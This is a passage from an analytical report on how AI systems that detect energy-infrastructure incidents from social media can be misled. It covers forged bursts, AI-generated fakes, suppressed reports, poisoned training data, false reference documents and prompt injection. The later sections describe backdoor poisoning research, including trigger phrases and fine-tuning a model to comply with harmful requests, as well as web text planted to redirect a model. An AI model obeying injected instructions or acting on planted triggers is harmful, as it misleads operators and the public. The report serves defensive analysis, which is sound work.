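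Traders had also had months to learn how much weight to give the president's posts. Axios' *Oil markets are tuning out Trump's "truths"* (2026), published nine days before the video, found that oil prices were reacting less and less to his posts about the war. The oil analyst Ben Cahill told Axios that markets had overreacted in the first weeks, when little other information was available. A detector that gives every official account the same fixed weight would not learn to discount the president's posts as traders did.

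Less prominent accounts produced simpler fakes throughout the war. Annahar's *False video of Riyadh refinery explosions circulates amid Gulf-Iran tensions* (2026) describes an AI-generated TikTok video supposedly showing Iranian missiles hitting a Saudi refinery. Four days later, in *Fact Check*, Adhikari (2026) examined another video, of a missile destroying an Israeli power plant, and found no reports of such a strike. Both claims were easy to believe because missiles were hitting the region at the time.

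Some forgers put false captions on real footage instead of generating video with AI. Thai PBS's *Russia-Ukraine war footage distorted as recent Iranian strikes* examined a video that supposedly showed burning refineries in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The broadcaster compared the video with Google Earth and identified the place as Primorsk, a Russian oil port that Ukraine had struck in March. Software that looks for signs of AI generation would not catch such a video, because the footage is real.

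Misbar's *Misleading Video Circulates as Strike on U.S. Intelligence Site and Oil Refineries* (2026) found that media outlets and social media accounts had both shared out-of-context footage of an oil facility fire with a similar claim. A detector that treats each outlet as a separate source would count these as several independent reports, even though none of the outlets had seen the fire.

Claims of cyberattacks are harder to disprove than claims of fires. Hacktivists, who break into computer systems for political ends, sometimes falsely announce that they have breached an energy company, or present a minor intrusion as control of a plant. A phone call established that Columbian Chemicals was not on fire, but a company accused of losing control of its computers may have to search them before it can confidently deny the claim. The screenshots that hackers offer as proof may come from an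 older leak or from another company.

### What generated media change

Paying people to write fake posts was cheap even before generative AI. Ludmila Savchuk, who worked at the Internet Research Agency for two and a half months, told Chen that she earned 41,000 roubles a month, then about $777. She worked two days in every four and had to produce between 165 and 215 posts and comments over each pair of shifts, which comes to roughly 50 or 60 cents in wages per item. A burst of the minimum size, three posts, would have cost less than two dollars, so AI saves a forger almost nothing on it.

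The savings matter much more for a hoax as large as the Louisiana one, which Chen thought must have taken a team of programmers and writers. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, argues that AI has changed the economics of old kinds of deception rather than created a new kind. A model can write many differently worded versions of one claim, translate them, adapt them to local communities and run invented personas that appear to agree with one another. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements.

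Faked reports that describe the same event in different words get past a filter that removes exact copies, and software that groups reports by word overlap may count them as separate events. Software that compares meanings will probably group them together, but they will then look like reports from many people who noticed the same event.

Current language models and synthetic voices can also help forgers avoid some of the mistakes that exposed earlier ones. Chen describes the agency's posts as full of logical and grammatical mistakes. He also noticed that the narrator of the fake Islamic State video seemed to be the same man as in a later hoax about a police shooting in Atlanta, because he was trying to sound American and not quite succeeding.

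Fake pictures have improved in the same way. In 2023, the fence in the Pentagon image revealed that it was fake, but *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) lists features that now help to make an emergency image credible, including recognisable local details and legible signs. A detector might use the same details to work out where an event took place, so a good fake could also provide the location the detector needs. Labelling a fake as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent trouble. The same paper cites Chinese state media reporting that authorities detained someone for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post was labelled as AI-generated.

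People and software both mistake fake images for real ones and real images for fakes. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that five days into the war with Iran, users were sharing false images as real and flagging real ones as false. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes how an influencer tried to discredit a photograph of a burnt corpse with a supposed screenshot from a free online detector, which implied that the picture was AI-generated. A version of the picture with a dog in place of the body was also circulating, which added to the confusion.

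An operator therefore can't treat such a tool's result as final. Staff may respond to a nonexistent fire if the tool passes a fake picture of a burning substation, or ignore a real fire if it rejects a genuine picture. Even a perfect tool would establish only how someone made the picture, not whether the report is true. A person who really saw smoke might illustrate the report with a generated image, and a person inventing a fire can use an old photograph.

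### Whether platforms remove the accounts in time

Large platforms remove accounts that work together to deceive, which makes a long campaign harder to sustain because the forgers have to keep replacing them. Removal offers much less protection against a single false alert, because a burst of forged posts can trigger one as soon as the third post appears, and deleting the posts an hour later does not withdraw the alert.

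Twitter suspended the Bloomberg Feed account the same morning the account posted the Pentagon picture, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the fall in the Dow had lasted only four minutes. Facebook blocked access to the original post after independent fact-checkers examined it, while RT and ZeroHedge deleted their own tweets. Twitter was far slower to act in the Louisiana case. On 13 December 2014, three months after the hoax, many of the same Twitter accounts began to post about an invented Ebola outbreak in Atlanta.

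Researchers studying the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing found 31,919 new Twitter accounts that had posted about it within days. Smithsonian Magazine reports that two months later Twitter had suspended 6,073 of them, or 19%. Many of the other accounts may have belonged to honest people, so this figure is not a detection rate. It does show that a platform may still be sorting out accounts weeks after an emergency has ended.

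These cases are old, and platforms have changed since then, in some ways for the worse. The Washington Post's coverage of the Pentagon picture noted that Elon Musk had laid off the Twitter team that checked viral trends and had turned verification into a largely automated service for paying customers. Independent estimates of the share of Twitter accounts that are automated range from 5% to 25%, according to *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (Akhtar, Ikram and colleagues, 2023). The paper also found only 15 papers on detecting coordinated campaigns, compared with 35 on detecting single bots.

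Platforms also control only part of the information a detector uses. Closing every Twitter account used in the Columbian Chemicals hoax would not have stopped the text messages or removed the cloned news sites. The Kharg Island video came from the president's own account, so a search for fake accounts would not have found it.

Some invented events have passed through detection software and reached the security teams that rely on it. In Factal's *The rising cost of misinformation and noise in risk intelligence*, the company's cofounder Cory Bergman described a sharp increase over several months of 2024 in clients asking its editors to verify posts that turned out to be false or misleading. The clients had found the posts through social media detection tools. His example is a post on X that falsely reported a "massive explosion" at the Eiffel Tower with three people dead. Bergman gives no figures,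 and he has a commercial reason to stress the problem because Factal sells verification by journalists, but his account is still direct testimony.

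## Suppressed reports of events that did happen

A detector can miss a real blackout because too few reports of it arrive. People may be unable to send reports, for example because a phone line is jammed. A platform or government may remove or forbid reports, or irrelevant material may bury them. The outage may also cut off the people who would have written them. Only some of these causes involve an adversary, but the detector receives similarly few reports in every case.

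### How much suppression it takes

Suppose an outage yields five usable reports on average and the detector needs at least three, as the Twitter system of Bauman and colleagues did. If people report independently, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* reports is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, where λ is the average. The detector misses the outage if it receives zero, one or two reports. With λ = 5, the probability of a miss is e^(−5)(1 + 5 + 12.5), or 12.5%.

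If an adversary removes each report with the same probability, independently of the others, the number of remaining reports still follows a Poisson distribution, but with a lower average.

| Share of reports removed | Average number left | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 87.5% |
| Half | 2.5 | 45.6% |
| 80% | 1 | 8.0% |

An outage that yields 50 reports on average is much harder to hide. Removing 80% of them leaves ten on average, and the detector still finds the outage 99.7% of the time. Suppression therefore works best on events with few witnesses, such as a fire at a remote pumping station.

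Real reports are not fully independent. Neighbours read one another's posts and add their own, and a failed phone mast cuts off reports from a whole district at once. If something removed every report in 80% of outages and none in the rest, the average loss of reports would be the same as in the last row of the table, but the chance of detection would be 17.5% instead of 8.0%.

The operator could lower the threshold to one report. The detector would then still catch 63% of these outages after an adversary had removed 80% of the reports, but a single forged post could also trigger an alert.

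### Flooded phone lines in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also flooded at least one company's call centre with calls. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government team that handled cyber emergencies in industrial systems, reports that the calls disrupted customers' outage reports and the company's coordination. The account comes from interviews with staff and managers at six Ukrainian organisations, and the American investigators could not independently review the technical evidence.

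*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's security centre, and SANS, a security training institute, puts the number of calls in the thousands. The calls kept customers from reporting outages. At first the attackers seemed to want to stop customers from telling operators how far the outages extended. After reviewing all the evidence, E-ISAC and SANS thought it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers, who could not get help or information.

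The operators knew about the blackout despite the flood. They were locked out of their workstations but could watch the intruders' actions on their screens. However, the attackers also wiped computers at all three companies and, at one, cut off the internal phone system that linked staff to regional offices and substations. A distributor attacked this way can lose telemetry and customer reports at the same time.

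Neither account mentions an AI detector, and phone calls are not public information. They can still affect public information, because many utilities' outage maps draw on systems that rely on customers' calls. A flood of calls could lower the outage count on a public map, and in any service that copies the map, without anyone tampering with the map. ICS-CERT considers such floods difficult to counter, though telephone providers may be able to reduce their effect before the calls reach the company.

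### Reports buried in other material

Relevant posts are scarce even when nobody is trying to hide them. Paul and colleagues counted posts about seven hurricanes. Among the posts without location tags, the share containing an outage-related keyword ranged from 1.4% for Harvey to 5.5% for Maria.

An adversary could make reports of real events harder to find by adding noise. In the earlier invented example of the burst algorithm, a quiet region produced one post every 12 hours, and three posts ten minutes apart were enough for a burst. Suppose the adversary publishes vague complaints about power cuts that pass the classifier, until the region averages one post an hour and the operator accepts that rate as normal. If the other settings stay the same, each ten-minute gap now improves the fit by about 0.5 instead of 2.9, so the algorithm would need 11 posts ten minutes apart to declare a burst.

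This follows from the published algorithm, not from a documented attack. The adversary would also have to build up the noise slowly, because a sudden jump from two posts a day to 24 could register as a burst. A better classifier would remove more of the innocent irrelevant posts, but it would have more trouble with posts written to pass as outage reports.

### Witnesses cut off by the outage

Home internet connections and mobile phone masts need electricity. Freedom House, an organisation that monitors political and internet freedom, reports that blackouts caused by Russian strikes have repeatedly disconnected Ukrainians from broadband. Many people then turned to mobile internet, which overloaded the networks and left users with poor service or none. Ukrainian internet providers use generators to keep customers online.

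Paul and colleagues similarly suspect that damaged networks kept many Puerto Ricans from posting after Hurricane Maria, which drew far fewer outage-related posts than Hurricane Sandy. A detector that used only the number of reports would have ranked Sandy above Maria, even though outage keywords appeared in a larger share of the posts about Maria (5.5%) than of those about Sandy (4.0%).

The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from damaged networks, because Sandy struck a far more populous area and the example keywords in the paper are English, while most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish. Damaged networks are still a plausible explanation. An attacker who deliberately cuts a town's power may, by that act alone, also prevent many residents from reporting the outage. The remaining reports may come mainly from the edges of the blackout, where phones still work, and make it look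 smaller than it is.

### Wartime limits on publishing damage

Ukraine restricts reports of damage to its energy system because they can help Russia judge whether a strike succeeded and choose what to hit next. *Order No. 73* (2022), issued by the Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine, restricts information about the results of strikes on critical infrastructure until the authorities publish it. A government notice, *The Ministry of Culture calls for informational silence*, asks people to follow a similar rule on social networks and messaging apps. In Ukrinform's *Real prison terms possible*, the head of a state centre against disinformation warns that people who share videos of attack sites could spend years in prison.

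On 28 November 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the government to prohibit the media from covering damage to critical infrastructure and the time needed to restore it, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine restricts reporting on impact of Russian strikes* (2026). The decree did not explain how the ban would be enforced. His adviser Dmytro Lytvyn conceded that enforcement would be complicated because many posts about such damage come from anonymous channels on the messaging app Telegram. If the ban stops established news outlets but not these channels, AI detection systems will lose their most trustworthy sources and have to rely on those that are hardest to verify.

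*Без світла, води та права знати* (Дуніна, 2026) reports that experts warn the limits could leave people unprepared for long power cuts and prevent the public from checking how officials spend billions on repairs and protection. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025) recognises the need both to be open about damage and to keep intelligence from the enemy. It also describes how the energy ministry and the grid operator, Ukrenergo, regularly told the public about the state of the grid, repairs and expected disruptions. Such updates help counter pro-Russian channels, which have spread false reports of widespread blackouts.

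Despite the earlier limits, images of the damage still reached the public. In a May 2024 survey cited by Jermalavičius and colleagues, 57% of respondents had seen photos or videos showing the extent of damage to energy facilities.

A government could publish less detailed data instead of none. DiXi Group's *Access to public information in the energy sector* (2023), a Ukrainian study, assesses the risk of publishing data by how much the figures are aggregated across time and place and how soon they appear. An enemy could learn little about which substation to strike from a national monthly total released after a delay. Such a total is also nearly useless for event detection, which needs a place and a time quickly. Ukrainian operators still have their own telemetry, so the loss affects outsiders such as aid organisations and researchers more.

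ACLED (2025), an organisation that records political violence around the world, uses a language model to read its notes on attacks in Ukraine and tag the attacks that targeted or damaged energy infrastructure. After six months of checks, the energy tag was correct for 95.6% of the events that the model had tagged or whose notes contained an energy keyword. A strike that nobody reported has no notes, so missing it does not lower this score. ACLED also tags attacks that reportedly caused a power outage, even if nobody has described the damage, which may recover some of the strikes that publication limits would otherwise hide.

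Russia imposes similar limits. The Kyiv Independent's *Moscow bans publication of drone strike aftermath without official approval* reports that the capital's ban applies to residents and emergency services as well as the media. UNN's *At least 12 regions of Russia have introduced fines for publishing photos* mentions 42 cases that officials in the Kaluga region sent to court. Software that looks for damage at Russian refineries therefore also works from an incomplete record.

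### Closed data feeds and internet shutdowns

Detectors can also lose data that doesn't come from witnesses. In March 2024, Ukraine's energy regulator, NEURC, issued *Resolution 614* (2024), which closed public access to the platforms where wholesale energy companies disclose inside information, meaning unpublished facts that could move prices. The regulator kept its own access. Energy Community's *On the termination of the data publication in the electricity market* (2025) reports that two Ukrainian electricity trading operators announced on 30 December 2024 that they were ending data publication. One of them cited martial law but explained the legal basis only in very general terms. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Ukraine's gas storage operator had already stopped publishing recent operating data in March 2022 and said it would resume full publication when hostilities ended. Outsiders can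 no longer check these sources for unusual prices or gas withdrawals, which can reveal a disruption that nobody has posted about.

A social media company can have a similar effect by restricting the posts it supplies to detectors. Paul and colleagues used a commercial service with access to every tweet. If a detector in the Poisson example went from full access to a random 20% sample, its chance of finding the outage would fall from 87.5% to 8.0%. The fall would be the same if someone had deleted the other posts, but here the people who wrote them would see nothing wrong.

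People cannot post during a mobile-internet shutdown. The Kyiv Independent describes Russia's shutdowns and its blocks on YouTube and WhatsApp as part of a wider effort to tighten control over information. When service returns, people may post about what they saw hours earlier, and a burst detector may mistakenly place the event at the end of the shutdown.

### Treating silence as a signal

An operator can set the detector to raise an alarm when the number of posts from a region falls far below normal. Posts about outages are too rare to reveal such a drop. The utility in the test by Bauman and colleagues had about 1.75 eyewitness reports a day, and at that rate a Poisson process would produce none on about one day in six. The detector therefore has to count posts on every subject and compare the total with what is normal for that place, hour and day of the week.

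Even then, small drops happen by chance. Suppose each region averages 20 posts an hour and the detector raises an alarm at ten or fewer. In a Poisson model, about 1.1% of ordinary hours would trigger an alarm. With 281 regions, the number in the American Twitter system, that would mean about 73 false alarms a day. Lowering the limit to five posts would cut this to about one every two days, but the detector would miss more partial outages. An outage that halved a region's traffic would trigger an alarm in only 7% of the affected hours, compared with 58% at the higher limit. An outage that removed 90% of the traffic would trigger one in 98% of the affected hours, even at the lower limit. Alarms based on a drop in posts are therefore much better at detecting a near-total loss of communication than a partial one.

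Real traffic also varies more than this model assumes. People post less on some holidays, and they leave home before a hurricane whether or not the power later fails. A fault at the platform or in the collecting software can look like silence across the whole country. The detector should therefore record whether each source responded to its request, so that it can distinguish missing data from a quiet region.

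An adversary can also suppress reports of an event without noticeably reducing the total number of posts. If only three posts mention a substation fire, deleting them barely changes the city's total, and flooding the city's feeds with irrelevant posts to hide them raises it. Ukraine's publication limits may not trigger an alarm that detects drops in posting either, because people who stop writing about damaged power stations can keep posting about everything else.

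## Poisoned training data and reference material

A forged burst of posts usually causes one false alert, and the deception ends when someone phones the site. Poisoning can last much longer, because the false material stays in sources the detector reuses and can affect how it handles reports months later. An adversary might plant it in the examples and web text used to train a model, in the documents the detector looks up when it assesses a new report, or on a web page whose text a language model treats as an instruction.

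### Wrong labels in a small training set

A wrong label does the most damage when there are few labels. Bauman and colleagues needed only 40 labelled posts for one version of their outage classifier. They labelled ten random posts and trained a model on them. An algorithm then picked the ten unlabelled posts whose labels would, by its estimate, reduce the model's errors most. They labelled those posts, retrained the model, and repeated the process until its scores levelled off.

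After training on only 30 labels, the model already had an F1 score (2PR/(P + R), for precision P and recall R) of 0.697, close to that of the classifier trained on 3,200 posts. But each label has much more influence in such a small set. Three wrong labels would be 10% of the 30, compared with less than 0.1% of the 3,200.

The 40-label classifier was a naive Bayes model, which weighs each word by how much more often it appears in eyewitness reports than in other posts. Suppose 10 of 30 labelled posts are eyewitness reports, and the word "transformer" appears in two of them and in one of the other 20 posts. With a standard correction for small counts, seeing the word multiplies the odds that a new post is an eyewitness report by 2.75. If someone mislabels the two eyewitness reports that contain the word, the factor drops to 0.6, so the word lowers the odds instead. In a set of 3,200 posts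 with the same proportions, the same two mistakes would only lower the factor from about 4.0 to 3.9.

Bauman and colleagues did not test wrong labels, and their published results come from the larger classifier. A utility that followed their suggestion and adapted the method to gas or water failures with 40 labels would be much more exposed to wrong labels.

An adversary may not need access to the labels if the operator retrains the detector on its own past alerts. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) describes this risk in systems that scan public posts for warnings of cyberattacks. A false text that gets past the classifier can enter the next training set as a genuine example. In the paper's tests, texts generated to imitate security warnings got past a specialised classifier 97% of the time and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 75% of the time. These figures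 don't measure the damage after retraining.

Analysts normally check alerts before they are reused as training data. But if the analysts only reread the posts, as often happened in the national test of the Twitter detector, they could approve a well-written forgery for the training set.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoning usually assumed that the adversary controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead tested attacks that used a fixed number of poisoned documents. The team was from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

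The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model received about 20 tokens, or fragments of text, per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to this text, each combining ordinary text with a trigger phrase and random gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some with different amounts of clean text.

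To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (how improbable a text is) of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

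The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary could try to infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less.

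The researchers did not test whether a trigger planted early survives the further training a commercial model goes through before release. In a related test with a trigger that switched the model's language, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. According to Anthropic's own account of the work, an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen pages into the training data.

Against an event detector, a trigger of this kind would mainly serve to suppress alerts. Anthropic suggests that someone could put a trigger on particular websites so that a poisoned model becomes useless when it retrieves them. A detector checking a report of a pipeline fire might then produce an unreadable summary instead of an alert. Staff would at least notice the failure, whereas they might miss a false statement in a readable summary.

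### Changing what a model states as fact

Implanting a false fact seems to take more poisoned documents than implanting a new trigger phrase. This is probably because a false claim about a well-known power station conflicts with accurate pages about it, while a new trigger phrase has no established meaning to contradict. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, and that less plausible facts needed more.

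*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a weaker effect in Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 40 false facts and measured how often it believed them. The rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The 250-document experiment used different models and training methods, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

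Poisoning could alter a model's knowledge of a local grid more easily than its knowledge of well-known facts. Which substation supplies a particular hospital may appear on only a handful of web pages, or on none, so little would contradict planted pages. However, an operator is more likely to keep such facts in its own database than to rely on a model's memory.

An adversary also has to get the documents past model developers' filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a website would reach a training set. Of 181,857 sampled pages, 3.4% had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments remained after the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, the estimated share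 of pages through which a planted comment would reach a training set.

At that rate, someone would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They did not post comments on real websites, whose defences against bots might lower the success rate, and they modelled the filters of only one openly published dataset.

Researchers then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text amounting to 0.1% of the training data raised preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points. Only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. With a hundredth as much planted text (about half a million tokens), the effect was 11.2 points before instruction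 tuning and 2.3 after. A similar amount of text was enough to create a reliable trigger in the 250-document experiment, but those models were not instruction-tuned afterwards.

A model that repeats a false fact when asked may not act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 statements for each of several countries, all naming the wrong capital. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The models then played a game in which they answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule picked a capital from their answers. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

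The poisoned models also did worse overall. Poisoned Gemma-2-9B led to the correct capital in 61.7% of games, compared with 88.1% for its truthful counterpart, but it picked the planted capital only about ten percentage points more often. Most of the extra errors were therefore cities that the false statements had not named. By analogy, a false statement about one substation might make a detector attribute an event to a third site that appeared in neither the true records nor the adversary's statement.

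Another test by Tian and Rizoiu more closely resembles the work of an event detector. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts and prompted it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Of the model's 36 answers, 15 presented arson arrests as fact, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text and three of 36 after training on corrected posts. The rate was highest in the briefings, at seven of nine.

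The false posts made up 1.76% of the text in this training run, a share no adversary could realistically reach in the training data of a large commercial model. That share is more plausible when a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand local posts. The number of assertions in 12 answers also varied between runs, from two to eight.

### False entries in reference material

An adversary can mislead a detector without changing its model by planting a false reference document. Once the detector has stored the document, it can do harm whenever it is among the few passages retrieved. Researchers first worked on this problem in cybersecurity, where companies have long collected public reports of new software flaws and attacks.

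*Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) describes several kinds of false information an attacker could publish. A warning about a nonexistent flaw could divert defenders, and a wrong description of a real flaw could lead them to spend time on the wrong protection. A denial, which the paper calls "negative" intelligence, could lower the system's confidence in a true warning. The paper proposes scoring the credibility of each post before the system uses it.

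All of these have counterparts in energy. A denial is perhaps the most worrying, because it uses reference material to suppress true reports. For example, a false notice of planned maintenance, published in advance, could lead a detector to dismiss reports of a real outage as expected work.

Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, tested whether GPT-2, an early language model, could write convincing false cyber threat reports. They fine-tuned it on security news, technical reports and 16,000 records of software flaws. Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, then judged 56 texts each, half of them fake. They accepted the fakes as true in 220 of 280 judgments (79%) and the genuine texts in 206 of 280 (74%).

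By these counts, the experts were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The paper's text gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which does not match its table. The experts could not use a search engine, so the test measured how convincing the writing was rather than how well professionals verify reports in practice.

Ranade and colleagues also fed a fake report into software that builds a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The report concerned the hack of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. When they queried the graph for the techniques used in that hack, it returned two true ones and two from the fake report. They did not measure whether a defence system that relied on the graph made worse decisions.

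Real systems also make errors that no attacker caused. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave language models, including GPT-4o, 488 articles from the daily work of security analysts at a large technology company and asked which deserved attention. The models found most of the relevant articles but accepted many irrelevant ones. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gives a likely cause of mistakes in extracting details. A report on one attack often mentions other groups and older attacks, and models confuse these with the attack being reported.

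Newer models still have this problem. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on evidence from attacks. All three separated signs of an attack from harmless activity better than fixed rules did, but recovered only a fraction of the signs present. Only three of the 18 practitioners in the paper's survey used language models to produce threat reports. A wrong entry in a shared database may therefore be an extraction error rather than deliberate poisoning.

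Detectors that search the open web can pick up false pages even when nobody wrote those pages to target them. Tian and Rizoiu report that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. Most retrieval systems search by similarity, which favours text that closely resembles the question, so a person who can guess the question can write text that the search will favour.

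A planted page might also compete with few other pages about the same facility, because searches can return mostly material about the wrong one, as they did in the test on Christchurch and Broward County. If a system gives the model ten passages and nine are about other buildings, one false passage about the right building may determine the answer.

The damage may also be hard to measure, because a poisoned answer can be worse without being plainly wrong. In *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (2025), researchers attacked the reference material of an assistant that explains attacks on internet-connected devices. They scored ChatGPT-5 Thinking's answers from before and after the attack on four measures, and had several other language models do the same. An operator in an emergency would not have an earlier answer for comparison.

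### Web text that a model treats as an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the text it should analyse as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow a command written into a web page instead of only reading it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker could put such a command on a page about a refinery to try to make the model leave a fire out of its summary or call a minor fault an emergency. The risk grows when the model can also search the web or send messages, because it may then act on the instruction.

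One possible defence is a second model that looks for suspicious text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested a simple version based on GPT-4o. On a dataset for training hate speech filters, it caught every crude injected instruction and raised no false alarms. The researchers also rewrote texts subtly, with no visible command, so that a classifier would misjudge them. Across three datasets, the defence missed 92% to 100% of these rewrites.

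For one kind of rewrite in the hate speech collection, it also flagged about 21% of the harmless texts and only about 1% of the manipulated ones. If a filter randomly removed 21% of honest outage posts, all three posts in a burst of three would get through only about half the time. A newer model might do better, but an operator would have to measure both kinds of error on its own posts before relying on it.

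Another approach is to separate source text from instructions. One model, with no access to other tools, reads the web page and fills in fixed fields such as the place, time and type of event. Ordinary software checks each entry's format, and only the checked fields go to the model that writes the alert. A command on the page then has few ways to reach the second model, unless a field accepts free text.

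Separation loses detail, because a field for the type of event has no room for a witness's remark that the smoke seemed to come from the building next door. It also doesn't protect against ordinary lies.

### Keeping clean copies and testing new versions

An operator can limit how long poisoning lasts by keeping dated snapshots of its training data and reference documents, with a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different code. Hashes help against an attack that Graf and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, in which someone buys expired web addresses that a published dataset still lists. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the new owner's text. If the publisher recorded a hash for each page, the replaced text will not match it. Harmless edits, such as spelling corrections,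 also cause mismatches, so the user has to discard every page that doesn't match or check it by hand.

A hash cannot reveal that a page was already false when the operator first saved it. Snapshots are still useful, because the operator can return to a version from before the false page arrived and train again. Retraining a small classifier takes little computing. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four multi-chip machines to train their model with 1.3 billion parameters. Most companies could not afford to retrain a leading commercial model.

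Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing snapshots of the same page and treating newly added comments as riskier, though they did not measure the overhead. This would suit a reference page that rarely changes, such as a list of power stations, but would work poorly for live reports, because new text from strangers is what an event detector collects.

Labels also need checking, and people have to do it. When Khurana and colleagues built their training set, three people judged each post, and the team kept only the 1,206 of 2,000 posts on which the three agreed well enough. An operator that did the same would pay for three judgments per post and lose about 40% of the examples, perhaps including the ambiguous ones from which a classifier could learn most.

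Before deploying an updated model, an operator can also test it on held-out examples, which are trusted cases kept out of training. This works best for detecting broad damage. Bauman and colleagues tested on 800 posts. If one in 200 of those were about a particular substation, poisoning that affected only those posts would change at most four answers. A trigger is even harder to find this way, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned by fine-tuning performed about as well on standard tests as clean ones.

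Asking a model directly about important facts can also falsely reassure an operator. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases after training on false information, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the planted one. Operators should therefore test the whole system's alerts and decisions as well as the model's answers.

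A worse score does not prove poisoning either. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on false statements about capitals, its accuracy on a broad test of 14,042 questions fell by 4.39 percentage points. Training on true statements lowered accuracy by nearly as much, and the 0.31-point difference could easily be chance. They could separate the effect of the false content from the effect of the training itself because they had written the false statements and could train a matching model on true ones. An operator that suspects poisoning cannot make this comparison because it does not know which statements to replace.

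## What a misled detector does to operators

An operator may take months to find out whether someone has poisoned its detector, and alerts keep arriving in the meantime. The harm from a false or missing alert depends on what staff do next. A security desk protects sites and the people on them, an outage desk sends out repair crews, and a government emergency centre coordinates responders and informs the public. Each checks alerts differently, so they are likely to make different mistakes.

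### False alerts at the three desks

If a detector reports an explosion beside a substation, the security desk can phone the site and look at its cameras. If nobody answers, it may evacuate the staff or send guards, which leaves other sites with less protection.

The outage desk has telemetry from large substations, so it can quickly disprove a forged report that one has failed. For a local line with few smart meters, the desk may have to send a crew to be sure. Forged reports therefore waste the most time on lines like these, where the utility has the greatest need for public information.

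A government emergency centre usually has no telemetry of its own and relies on utilities, local officials and the media. It may also have to make a public statement before the facts are clear. If it repeats a false report, other detectors may count the official statement as confirmation.

These effects are projections from how such desks work. There are fewer documented cases, and the one that most clearly disrupted operations involved a railway.

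### Trains stopped over a fake picture

In December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England, and a picture spread on social media that seemed to show severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped services across the bridge for about an hour and a half while inspectors examined it. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services. The bridge was undamaged, and the picture was probably AI-generated.

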